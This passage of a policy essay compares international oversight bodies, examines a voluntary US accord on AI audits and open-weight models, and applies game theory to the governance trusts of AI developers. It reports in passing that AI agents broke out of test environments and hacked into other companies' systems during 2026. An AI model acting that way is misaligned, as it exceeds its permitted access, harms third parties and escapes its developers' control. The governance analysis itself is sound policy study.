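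A year later Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. His proposal combined global rules with shared innovation and help for countries that lack computing power and expertise. A government that mainly wants AI for its schools and clinics may find this more attractive than an agency that only tests other countries' models. But the proposal, as Li announced it, did not provide for inspectors with access to frontier laboratories, and China had not signed the September call, which included a request for independent evaluators with access. China's support for global governance therefore doesn't show that it would let outsiders inspect its own developers.

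Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country was completely opposed to any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. An American official opposing the Panel in February had said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. That objection is harder to answer than a complaint about bureaucracy, because China would expect substantial influence in any agency it joined.

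The two governments have nevertheless agreed to talk. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

A warning through this channel could keep one government from mistaking the other's runaway agent for a deliberate attack. That would be valuable, but exchanging warnings is a much smaller task than running an agency. The announced arrangement does not include common tests or inspections, and it gives no role to the countries that signed the September call.

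Converting it into a treaty would be difficult. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told podcast host Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the need for ratification makes a treaty a non-starter. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. Harris also thinks nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China has stopped developing a system. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after a disaster kills many people, which would leave little time to build that technology.

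### How four existing bodies work

Altman has invoked both aviation and nuclear oversight, and other proposals refer to finance. The precedents give international bodies very different powers.

| Body and starting date | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | States, through treaties and safeguards agreements that the agency's board approves | The agency's own inspectors | The board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
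| International Civil Aviation Organization, 1947 | A council of 36 states, by a two-thirds vote | National authorities inspect airlines; the organisation audits the authorities | The organisation publishes serious failings; other states can restrict the country's airlines |
| Financial Action Task Force, 1989 | Member governments, by consensus | Experts from other governments | A public listing, and in the worst cases a call for financial countermeasures |
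| Basel Committee, 1974 | Central banks and banking supervisors, by consensus | National supervisors inspect banks; the Committee reviews each member's rules | A published grade, with no formal penalty |

The IAEA has the strongest inspection powers. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors measure the material, install seals and cameras, and take samples that can reveal undeclared nuclear work. Nuclear programmes are easier to check than AI because enriching uranium takes specialised plants and leaves physical traces. A trained model is a file that can be copied, and better software around it can make it more capable without any new training.

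The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is more lenient with its five recognised nuclear powers. They choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection and keep their weapons programmes outside the system. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect countries that might someday build a frontier model while leaving the United States and China largely alone. Inspectors also cannot stop a determined government. The International Atomic Energy Agency found North Korea in breach in 1993, but the country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

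The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) relies on national regulators, and its standards are easier to refuse. A government that cannot follow a standard may notify ICAO that its own rules differ, but other countries can then decide whether to let its airlines in. In 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico's oversight fell short of ICAO standards and lowered the country's rating. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its earlier rating in 2023.

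The Mexican aviation case is the closest working example of what LaForge and Orr propose, since access to a valuable market depended on meeting a common standard. It worked because Mexico had an aviation authority that could correct the faults. The United States has no equivalent regulator with compulsory powers over frontier AI, so an AI version of ICAO would have no regulator to audit in the most important country.

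The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sends teams of officials from other member governments to judge whether a country has laws against money laundering and whether they work. Besides its blacklist, it publishes a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Being on either list hurts a country because it needs the financial markets that FATF's members control. Middle powers that listed the United States for poor AI oversight would lack this leverage because they depend on American suppliers.

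The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is the loosest of the four. The central bank governors of ten large economies set it up in 1974 after a German bank, Herstatt, failed and left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. (Brookings' article on the G7 offer dates the Committee to after the 2008 financial crisis, which is when it wrote the Basel III rules.) Its decisions have no legal force until members adopt them at home. In 2014 its reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the Committee could not impose a fine.

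A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, attributes the Committee's success to its members being officials with roughly the same job in each country. AI has no such group. Few countries have an AI ministry, and according to the essay, the existing ones cannot investigate or punish companies. The national institutes that OpenAI wants to connect are the nearest counterpart, but they mostly test models by agreement with developers, whereas a banking supervisor can order a bank to raise more capital.

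### Vetoes, delay and the absent hosts

An agency that enforced its rules as the IAEA does would refer serious breaches to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each protect its own developers by vetoing a resolution. The IPS Journal essay points to a partial solution in the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, under which members approve country assessments by "consensus minus one", so a government cannot single-handedly block criticism of itself. The same rule would let an AI agency publish a damning report on American or Chinese oversight. Any penalty would still have to come from national governments, as it does in aviation.

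AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told the news agency AWP that the EU and the American government could already act by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He wants prison for executives and fines in the billions for companies. This is a good argument against waiting for a treaty before acting, but a weaker argument against negotiating one, since governments can enforce existing laws in the meantime.

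Supporters also use historical examples to counter the charge that intergovernmental agencies are slow. The IPS Journal essay cites the International Energy Agency, which governments created quickly after the oil shock of the 1970s, and FATF, which they created in 1989. In both cases, governments moved quickly by first deciding what the new body needed to do. FATF began with 16 members and issued its first 40 recommendations within a year. A few governments could similarly agree on a form for reporting AI incidents or pay for a joint testing laboratory without waiting for the whole UN.

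Penalties took longer. FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, 11 years after it was founded, and the Basel Committee took 14 years to agree on its first capital standard. An AI agency could have useful standards by the Geneva summit, but its founders shouldn't promise strong enforcement that soon.

FATF's founders included the United States, Britain, Japan and Switzerland, so they already controlled many of the markets they wanted to police. The September signatories lack that advantage, since none of them is home to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The IPS Journal essay itself includes an example of the risk when the United States stays outside. Governments agreed through the OECD in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but according to the essay, that effort unravelled when Trump withdrew American support.

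An agency could still be useful without the host states, but its first tasks should be different. Members could agree on what counts as an incident, pool evidence when an AI agent breaks into their systems, and train evaluators whose findings they all accept. They could not send those evaluators into a laboratory in California or Hangzhou without permission. If Harris is right that a disaster would get Trump and Xi to negotiate, the middle powers could contribute most by having a tested way to verify compliance with whatever the two agree.

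## The case against a central authority

The leaders who signed the September call wanted to explore a new institution for frontier AI. The Trump administration, many supporters of open-weight models and some scholars of international governance think a single authority would be a mistake, but for different reasons. The administration wants few new rules from anyone. Open-weight supporters distrust the large companies that would help write the rules. The scholars accept that AI needs many rules but would rather have several bodies make them.

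### Washington's argument

On 29 September, hours before he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump promised never to stifle AI and rejected calls for "guardrails", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). His administration's main reason is competition with China. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes the administration's view that regulation would invite China to overtake the United States. If an American model waits months for approval, a Chinese rival can catch up in that time, which the US government sees as both a military and a commercial danger.

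Officials also doubt that the country needs a new regulator. Trump said AI companies had agreed on "self-regulation", backed by the Justice Department and the FBI. This argument has some merit because hacking is already a crime, people can sue a company whose product injures them, and customers avoid suppliers they don't trust. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, called the Accord far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Sanger agrees with him about the delay. The Biden administration needed about 18 months to get China to accept one sentence saying that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

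The China argument is strongest against licensing, because a regulator that can withhold a licence can hold back a finished model. It is much weaker against audits and incident reports, since an auditor can read a company's logs while training continues. The Accord includes outside audits, so the administration evidently doesn't think they would make America lose its lead. Making the same audits compulsory would add some paperwork but probably little delay. Trump says the United States is "leading by a lot", which, if true, leaves some room for caution. His supporters can reply that new agencies usually add requirements over time, and that the country could lose its lead while Congress debates how to repeal a bad rule.

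Existing law also covers less than Trump's remark implies. American hacking law mainly punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, but when an agent breaks out of a test, perhaps nobody at the company intended it to.

### The Accord clause by clause

The Accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then lists four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length.

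- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also keep its models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways. The clause applies during training as well as deployment, so it reaches the kind of internal testing in which this summer's break-ins began.
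- **An internal team.** Employees check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company that intended very little could therefore pass.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

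The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. A closing passage says that it "may make sense to codify" the four steps in law eventually, and that the companies will carry them out whether or not the law requires them. Sanger writes that the companies also committed to embedding outside experts with the power to blow the whistle. That promise is not in any of the four clauses, though it resembles a proposal in Amodei's September essay.

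Even so, the audit clause was a change of direction. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials had distrusted the likely evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", but after the signing he praised the Accord for requiring them.

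Trump had suggested that a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 3 December, his AI task force and the six companies agreed on dates for each layer.

| Part of the Accord | What the companies agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | When the controls must be working |
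| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | How much authority it has over product teams |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies and what they must test |
| Board committee | "Aim" to hold a first compliance review by 31 January 2027 | What happens if it finds a breach |

The deadlines are less strict than they look. The White House statement, quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), requires only a plan for the technical controls by the end of December. A Chinese report, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), notes that the government and companies have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the one for the minimum standards, so some auditors may start before the standards they need are agreed.

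### What an outsider could enforce

An outsider can enforce almost nothing under the Accord. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the Accord sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and creates no government certification. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also has no common auditor and no single way of testing.

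Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses agents that leave their test environment. The auditor tells the board committee, which could order a repair or accept management's assurance that the problem is minor. The public may not know which it chose, because none of the four clauses requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. If an agent later escaped and damaged another company's servers, the victim could try to sue under ordinary law, but the Accord would give it no additional claim.

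In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors. Auditors have reason to want such rules, because without them those who do the work properly can lose business to those who don't.

The dates do make some failures easier to see. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the December meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. If a company hasn't hired an auditor by 31 December, journalists and legislators can ask why, and a company that falsely told investors it had complied could be sued. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described the Accord as only "a start".

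Ben Buchanan, who helped write the similar 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden White House knew voluntary promises would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. Trump revoked that order. For the Accord to develop the same way, the administration would have to accept the kind of federal rules it has been trying to avoid.

### Open weights and the fear of gatekeepers

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their flagship models private and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model.

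The June shutdown is a good argument for open weights. Customers lost Fable 5 because Anthropic controlled the model and the US government could give Anthropic orders. A hospital running a downloaded model on its own computers could have kept using it. In a 28 July essay, Zuckerberg argues more broadly that widely available AI protects against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Huang had argued four days earlier that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed his letter supporting open models.

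Opponents of a central standards body worry that the largest closed developers could afford to send it the most experts and would know its tests best. Those developers also lose customers to free models, which gives them a reason to favour rules that open models can't meet. Such rules might also raise the antitrust problems that face a developer-run body. Huang and Zuckerberg also have commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more organisations run their own models.

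Hassabis's proposed exemption for models below the frontier would not protect the most capable open models. According to Axios, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance by July.

The exemption's effect also depends on whether the threshold rises over time. If it stays fixed, more open models will cross it every year and lose their exemption. If it rises with the best models, the hacking skills that alarmed Washington in June could fall below it within a year or two, and developers could then publish models with those skills without testing them. A fixed threshold is safer for the public but gives open developers less freedom, so it is hard to see how any exemption could satisfy both sides.

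Open models arguably need testing before release more than closed ones do. A closed developer can block a dangerous user or withdraw a faulty model. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The open-weight objection is therefore a much stronger reason to keep closed developers from controlling the tests than to forgo testing. Having independent evaluators run the tests and publish their criteria would address much of the objection. The evaluators could also assess how much danger a model adds beyond that of models people can already download, because blocking a model no more dangerous than Kimi K3 would achieve little.

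Independent testing wouldn't solve the problem of foreign competition. An American rule can stop an American company from publishing its weights, but a Chinese developer can still publish an equally capable model, and users who wanted an open model would download that one instead. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing along with tighter controls on chips and on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These controls might slow Chinese developers, but they wouldn't affect weights already online.

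### Many bodies instead of one

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that it is too early to consolidate international AI governance because AI changes too quickly, and has too many uses, for any single body to understand it all. They prefer a network in which different governments, companies and experts work together on different problems. They see some overlap in this work as an advantage because it lets governments compare approaches and keeps one failure from stopping all the work.

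CAISI's reported stop-work order during the Mythos crisis supports the case against a central authority. If every country had depended on CAISI for its tests, testing might have stopped worldwide. Institutes in Britain, Japan and Singapore did not need Washington's permission to continue.

Two parts of such a network already produce useful work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. National standards bodies send experts to draft its standards and then vote on the drafts. In December 2023 the two organisations published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. To meet it, a company must assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks and the likely effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. Outside certifiers can check whether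 it has done so.

The Accord's signatories could use parts of ISO/IEC 42001 for their minimum internal standards. But the standard covers a company's procedures and doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be before release. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, but certification didn't guarantee that every test environment was secure, and the company's models still reached outsiders' systems during tests in 2026.

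The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government institutes that study and test AI models. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it took its present name in December 2025. In one joint exercise, led by Singapore, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts to see whether the models would help with crimes, reveal private information or let users bypass their safeguards. The safeguards were stronger in some languages and against some types of harm than others, and an AI model used to grade the answers was sometimes less reliable than human reviewers.

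A single institute would have struggled to do this well, because the work required people who could judge answers in each language. The published list of participants doesn't include the United States, so the other members evidently managed without it. They also chose models with public weights, so they didn't need a developer's permission to test them.

A network can learn quickly without rules changing quickly, so the claim that it adapts faster than one agency is only partly right. Institutes can arrange a joint test in months, but nobody has to act on the results, and ISO says that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

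### When the bodies disagree

Kerry and colleagues use the internet as a model because it has no central governing body. A loose collection of organisations maintains the technical standards that let computers exchange data. Engineers have an immediate reason to follow those standards, since a computer that ignores them cannot connect, but an AI developer can ignore a safety standard and still sell its model. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that engineers had to add security and privacy protections to the internet later. Learning from mistakes in this way could cause serious harm if the mistake is releasing the weights of a dangerous model.

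Suppose the British institute finds that a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack, while CAISI finds that it can't. The disagreement is useful if the release is months away, because the two teams can compare methods and find out who made a mistake. But if the release is tomorrow, somebody has to decide whether it goes ahead, usually the developer unless a government with legal power steps in. The European Commission could restrict the model in Europe, and Washington could try another export control. If the model has open weights, a single country that allows publication could effectively decide for everyone.

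In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to move beyond human control, Axios reports. A network could provide the measurements and agree on the warning signs, but it would also need a rule about who could order the slowdown.

European privacy law settles disputes between national regulators without replacing them. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European base usually leads, but others can object to its draft decision. If they can't agree, a board of all the regulators makes a binding decision. In one case, Ireland's regulator proposed ordering Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States but did not propose a fine. Other regulators objected, the board overruled Ireland, and Meta was fined 1.2 billion euros in 2023.

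AI institutes could use a similar arrangement, working separately and letting a joint board decide only when they disagreed about a serious danger. But the Meta case took nearly three years, so an AI board would need a much faster procedure for emergencies. Unlike the European regulators, the AI institutes also have no shared law or court to enforce it, and the Trump administration probably wouldn't let other countries outvote it on an American model.

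## What makes a developer's promise binding

As long as governments disagree about who can enforce a common rule, a lot depends on what developers promise. But there is an old argument that such promises can't bind at all. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that a ruler is never subject to his own laws, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. Whoever "can bind can release", he writes, and so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". A developer's board is in the same position when it adopts a safety framework that it could amend the next day.

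The word "only" limits the argument, though. It doesn't apply to a promise that somebody else has to agree to release.

### Giving someone else power over the outcome

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described how a buyer could do better by making some of his own options worse. The buyer is willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

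Companies do something similar whenever they sign a contract. Schelling points out that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued. This right helps them borrow money, since a promise to repay would be worth very little from a company that nobody could sue. A developer could use the same right by agreeing to pay its customers damages if it releases a model before outside testers have finished testing it.

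Schelling also saw that such a bet could fail if the seller found the third party and offered a modest sum to cancel it. Cancelling would cost much more if the buyer had bet with many people. Similarly, a developer could easily renegotiate a contract with one friendly auditor, but it would find it much harder to escape a duty owed to thousands of customers, or to the public under a statute.

### Why sincere promises fail

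A developer can make a promise sincerely and still break it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, where the plan that looks best in advance is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain and says it won't pay for flood defences there. Once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice, so people who foresee this will build.

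A developer might promise in January to hold its next model for three months of outside testing. The promise helps it recruit careful researchers and reassures legislators, and it costs nothing yet because the model doesn't exist. By June, when the model is ready and a rival is about to launch, the developer has had most of the benefit of its promise but still faces nearly all of the cost. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test of Anthropic's public mission to come when pursuing it gets expensive.

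A developer can be justified in changing its plans, for example if it learns that a safeguard it promised doesn't work or that a test it promised to run measures nothing useful. But a company that just wants to launch will be tempted to give the same explanation, and may believe it. Schelling notes that people who back down look for a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". This is a good reason to have someone outside the company judge whether the explanation is true.

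### A race between two developers

Competition makes the temptation worse, as a simple game can show. Two developers, A and B, each have a new model and must decide whether to wait for testing. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for each developer, taking everything into account, including the risk of an accident.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
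| A releases early | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing early and 3 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 2 by also releasing early and 1 by waiting. A therefore gains 1 by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Game theorists call early release a dominant strategy. Both developers release early and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited.

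A penalty for early release can change this outcome. If *p* is the probability that someone detects the breach and *S* is the size of the sanction, on the same scale as the other numbers, the expected penalty is *p* × *S*. Early release gains a developer exactly 1 whether or not the other waits, so waiting becomes the dominant strategy once *p* × *S* exceeds 1. With a 50% chance of detection and a sanction of 3, for example, the expected penalty is 1.5. Early release then gives A 2.5 instead of 4 if B waits, and 0.5 instead of 2 if B doesn't. A does better by waiting in both cases, and so does B, so they end up with 3 each and neither incurs the penalty.

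This result depends on the developer having no control over *p* or *S*. If the developer chooses which logs its auditor can read, and the chance of detection falls from 50% to 10%, the expected penalty drops to 0.3 and early release is dominant again. The sanction would have to exceed 10 to deter anyone, and if the chance of detection fell to zero, no sanction would be large enough. Early release is also dominant if detection stays at 50% but the developer can negotiate the sanction down from 3 to 1, because the expected penalty is then 0.5.

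A developer can also escape a promise by rewriting the rule. If its board can amend the framework the night before a launch, and the company loses 0.2 from the bad press, then it loses only 0.2 by breaking the promise, however severe the official penalty is. So a promise holds only if the developer would lose more from the least damaging way of escaping it than from keeping it.

Whoever imposes the penalty must also be credible. Slantchev's (2005) university lecture *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* applies the idea of credible commitment to threats as well as promises, and a penalty is a threat until it is imposed. A standards body funded by three developers' fees would lose income by expelling one of them. If the members doubt that it would do so, they should multiply *S* by the probability that it does.

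Suppose early release is worth $4 billion to a developer with an annual turnover of $65 billion, and the law allows a fine of 3% of turnover, as the EU's AI Act does. The fine would be $1.95 billion, which wouldn't deter the developer even if detection were certain. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected fine is about $0.98 billion, less than a quarter of the gain. To deter the developer at those odds, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion, or about 12% of turnover.

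A regulator that could also withdraw the model would deter early release more strongly. If withdrawal wiped out the whole $4 billion gain, getting caught would cost the developer $5.95 billion, including that gain. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss would be about $2.98 billion, so early release would still pay on average. It would stop paying once the chance of detection passed about 67%. Lawsuits and lost customers would lower that threshold.

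### Five tests

Each quantity in the game suggests something to check in a real promise.

1. Can outsiders see a breach? A promise to publish test results by a certain date is easy to check, and a promise to take appropriate care isn't. Schelling describes an American aid agency that said in 1950 that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had never fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had kept its word.
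2. Who judges it? Evidence of a breach leads to a penalty only if someone decides that it was one, and a developer that judges its own case can always find extenuating circumstances.
3. What does it cost? The answer has to count the chance that the enforcer really acts, and it has to be compared with what the developer gains by breaking the promise.
4. Who can change the rule? This is Hobbes's question, and the answer should include people who could change it indirectly, such as by replacing the trustees or directors who guard it.
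5. Does it lapse when rivals defect? A developer will more readily accept a promise with such a clause, but then outsiders have to know what its rivals are doing before they can tell whether the promise still applies.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to answer Hobbes by building a guardian into their structure. These guardians mainly determine who makes decisions and whose interests those people must consider. Neither was set up to enforce a particular promise, such as a three-month wait for testing.

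### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance stockholders' profits against the public interest. They have great freedom in how they do that, and only stockholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a further check the company added in 2023. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their own successors. According to Anthropic, trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined it.

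The Trust is a good defence against impatient investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Public shareholders have only 49.9% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, while a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries the other 50.1%. Shareholders who wanted faster releases could not elect a board that would order them. Anthropic has also warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, so they would find it hard to claim later that they had not been told.

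The Trust is a weaker defence against the founders. According to Head Topics, the Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect three more, and the founders have the majority of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, will sit on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust's majority therefore probably depends on a director who needs the founders' approval.

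If Anthropic released a model too early, outsiders might notice the release but not know about the argument that preceded it. The trustees don't run the company or set its strategy, and they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They could replace the directors they control, and the new board could dismiss him, but by then the model would have been on the market for weeks. Losing a board seat is also a small penalty compared with a multibillion-dollar launch, although it may matter more to directors who care about their reputations.

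The public cannot force Anthropic's trustees to act. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from before the share sale, quotes the Trust's lawyers as saying that the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the Trust. Most of the people the Trust is meant to protect belong to neither group.

The Trust's main weakness is that, from the start, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong. The required majority was to grow over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains that commitment becomes more necessary as the technology becomes more powerful. But Anthropic did not say how large the majorities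 were, and a critic learned the thresholds only by obtaining the company's charter from the State of Delaware (*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*).

The share sale changed who holds this power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's registration document, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If this is right, Hobbes's objection largely applies, since the people who run the company can release themselves with their employees' help. It doesn't apply completely, because many employees joined Anthropic for its mission and might refuse to help. But employees also tend to own shares, and it would take courage to vote for a delay that could halve their value.

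One defence of this arrangement is that trustees can be wrong too, and if nobody could overrule bad trustees, the company would have swapped one unaccountable group for another. The Trust would also become much more independent of management once enough founders have left, though that could be many years away. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company normally takes back the founders' special share without payment. The Trust keeps its right to appoint directors. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

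### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, which Anthropic's trustees have no power to do. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but doing so would have destroyed the organisation it was supposed to protect.

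In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, although it owned only about 26% of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the reorganisation in court but let it go ahead after OpenAI accepted several conditions. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

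In the two-developer game, the safety committee has the more useful power because it can stop a release instead of punishing someone afterwards. This removes the whole gain from launching early. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee ever blocks a release. A model released on time may have passed a strict review or a lax one, and the announced conditions did not require the committee to publish its reasons.

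In October 2025, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the corporation's board. The conditions required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least one more director who was not on that board. A foundation will find it hard to discipline a board on which most of its own directors sit. Anthropic's trustees are more independent in this respect.

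OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, made its promise to public officials. It can't rewrite its undertakings by itself, and the attorneys general can take it to court for ignoring those undertakings, so Hobbes's objection fails here. Schelling's worry about the third party still applies, because OpenAI can ask the attorneys general to release it. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if it did so when its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. Attorneys general are elected politicians with many other concerns. California's, Rob Bonta, counted OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he had won, which suggests that a threat to leave could persuade him.

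Fortune also discusses a paper that considers Anthropic's arrangement the better model, though not because it has resolved the conflict between mission and money. That seems right about the guardians' independence, but OpenAI's commitments look stronger on who can change the rules. Neither company's structure attaches a predictable penalty to breaking a promise, so a rival deciding whether to trust either company would have to guess.

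### Promises that depend on rivals

Both structures stay in place whatever other developers do, but many of the promises that matter most in a race depend on what rivals do. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration document as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

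A developer can attach such conditions in good faith. If it waits alone it gets 1, the worst result in the table, and it will probably never make a promise that guarantees that result. A conditional promise can also sustain cooperation without an outside enforcer if the developers face the same choice again with each new model. Suppose each promises to wait for as long as the other has always waited. A developer that breaks the agreement gets 4 instead of 3 once, then 2 instead of 3 in every later round.

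Whether this is enough depends on *d*, the weight a developer gives the next round relative to the present one. This weight is between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the developer is impatient or thinks there may not be a next round. The future losses add up to *d* / (1 − *d*), which is greater than 1 when *d* is above one half. Two developers who expect to compete for years can therefore hold each other to their promises. But Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A developer that thinks the next model could decide the race has little reason to fear what its rival will do afterward.

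A conditional promise can fail because developers doubt each other, even when both would like to keep it. Suppose there is a single release and the expected penalty for releasing early is 2, but the penalty lapses if the rival also releases early. A developer that releases early then gets 2 either way, because it gets 4 minus the penalty if its rival waits and an unpenalised 2 if its rival doesn't. A developer that waits gets 3 if its rival waits too and 1 if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore better only if the developer thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to wait. If the penalty applied regardless of what the rival did, waiting would be better however likely the developer thought its rival was to wait.

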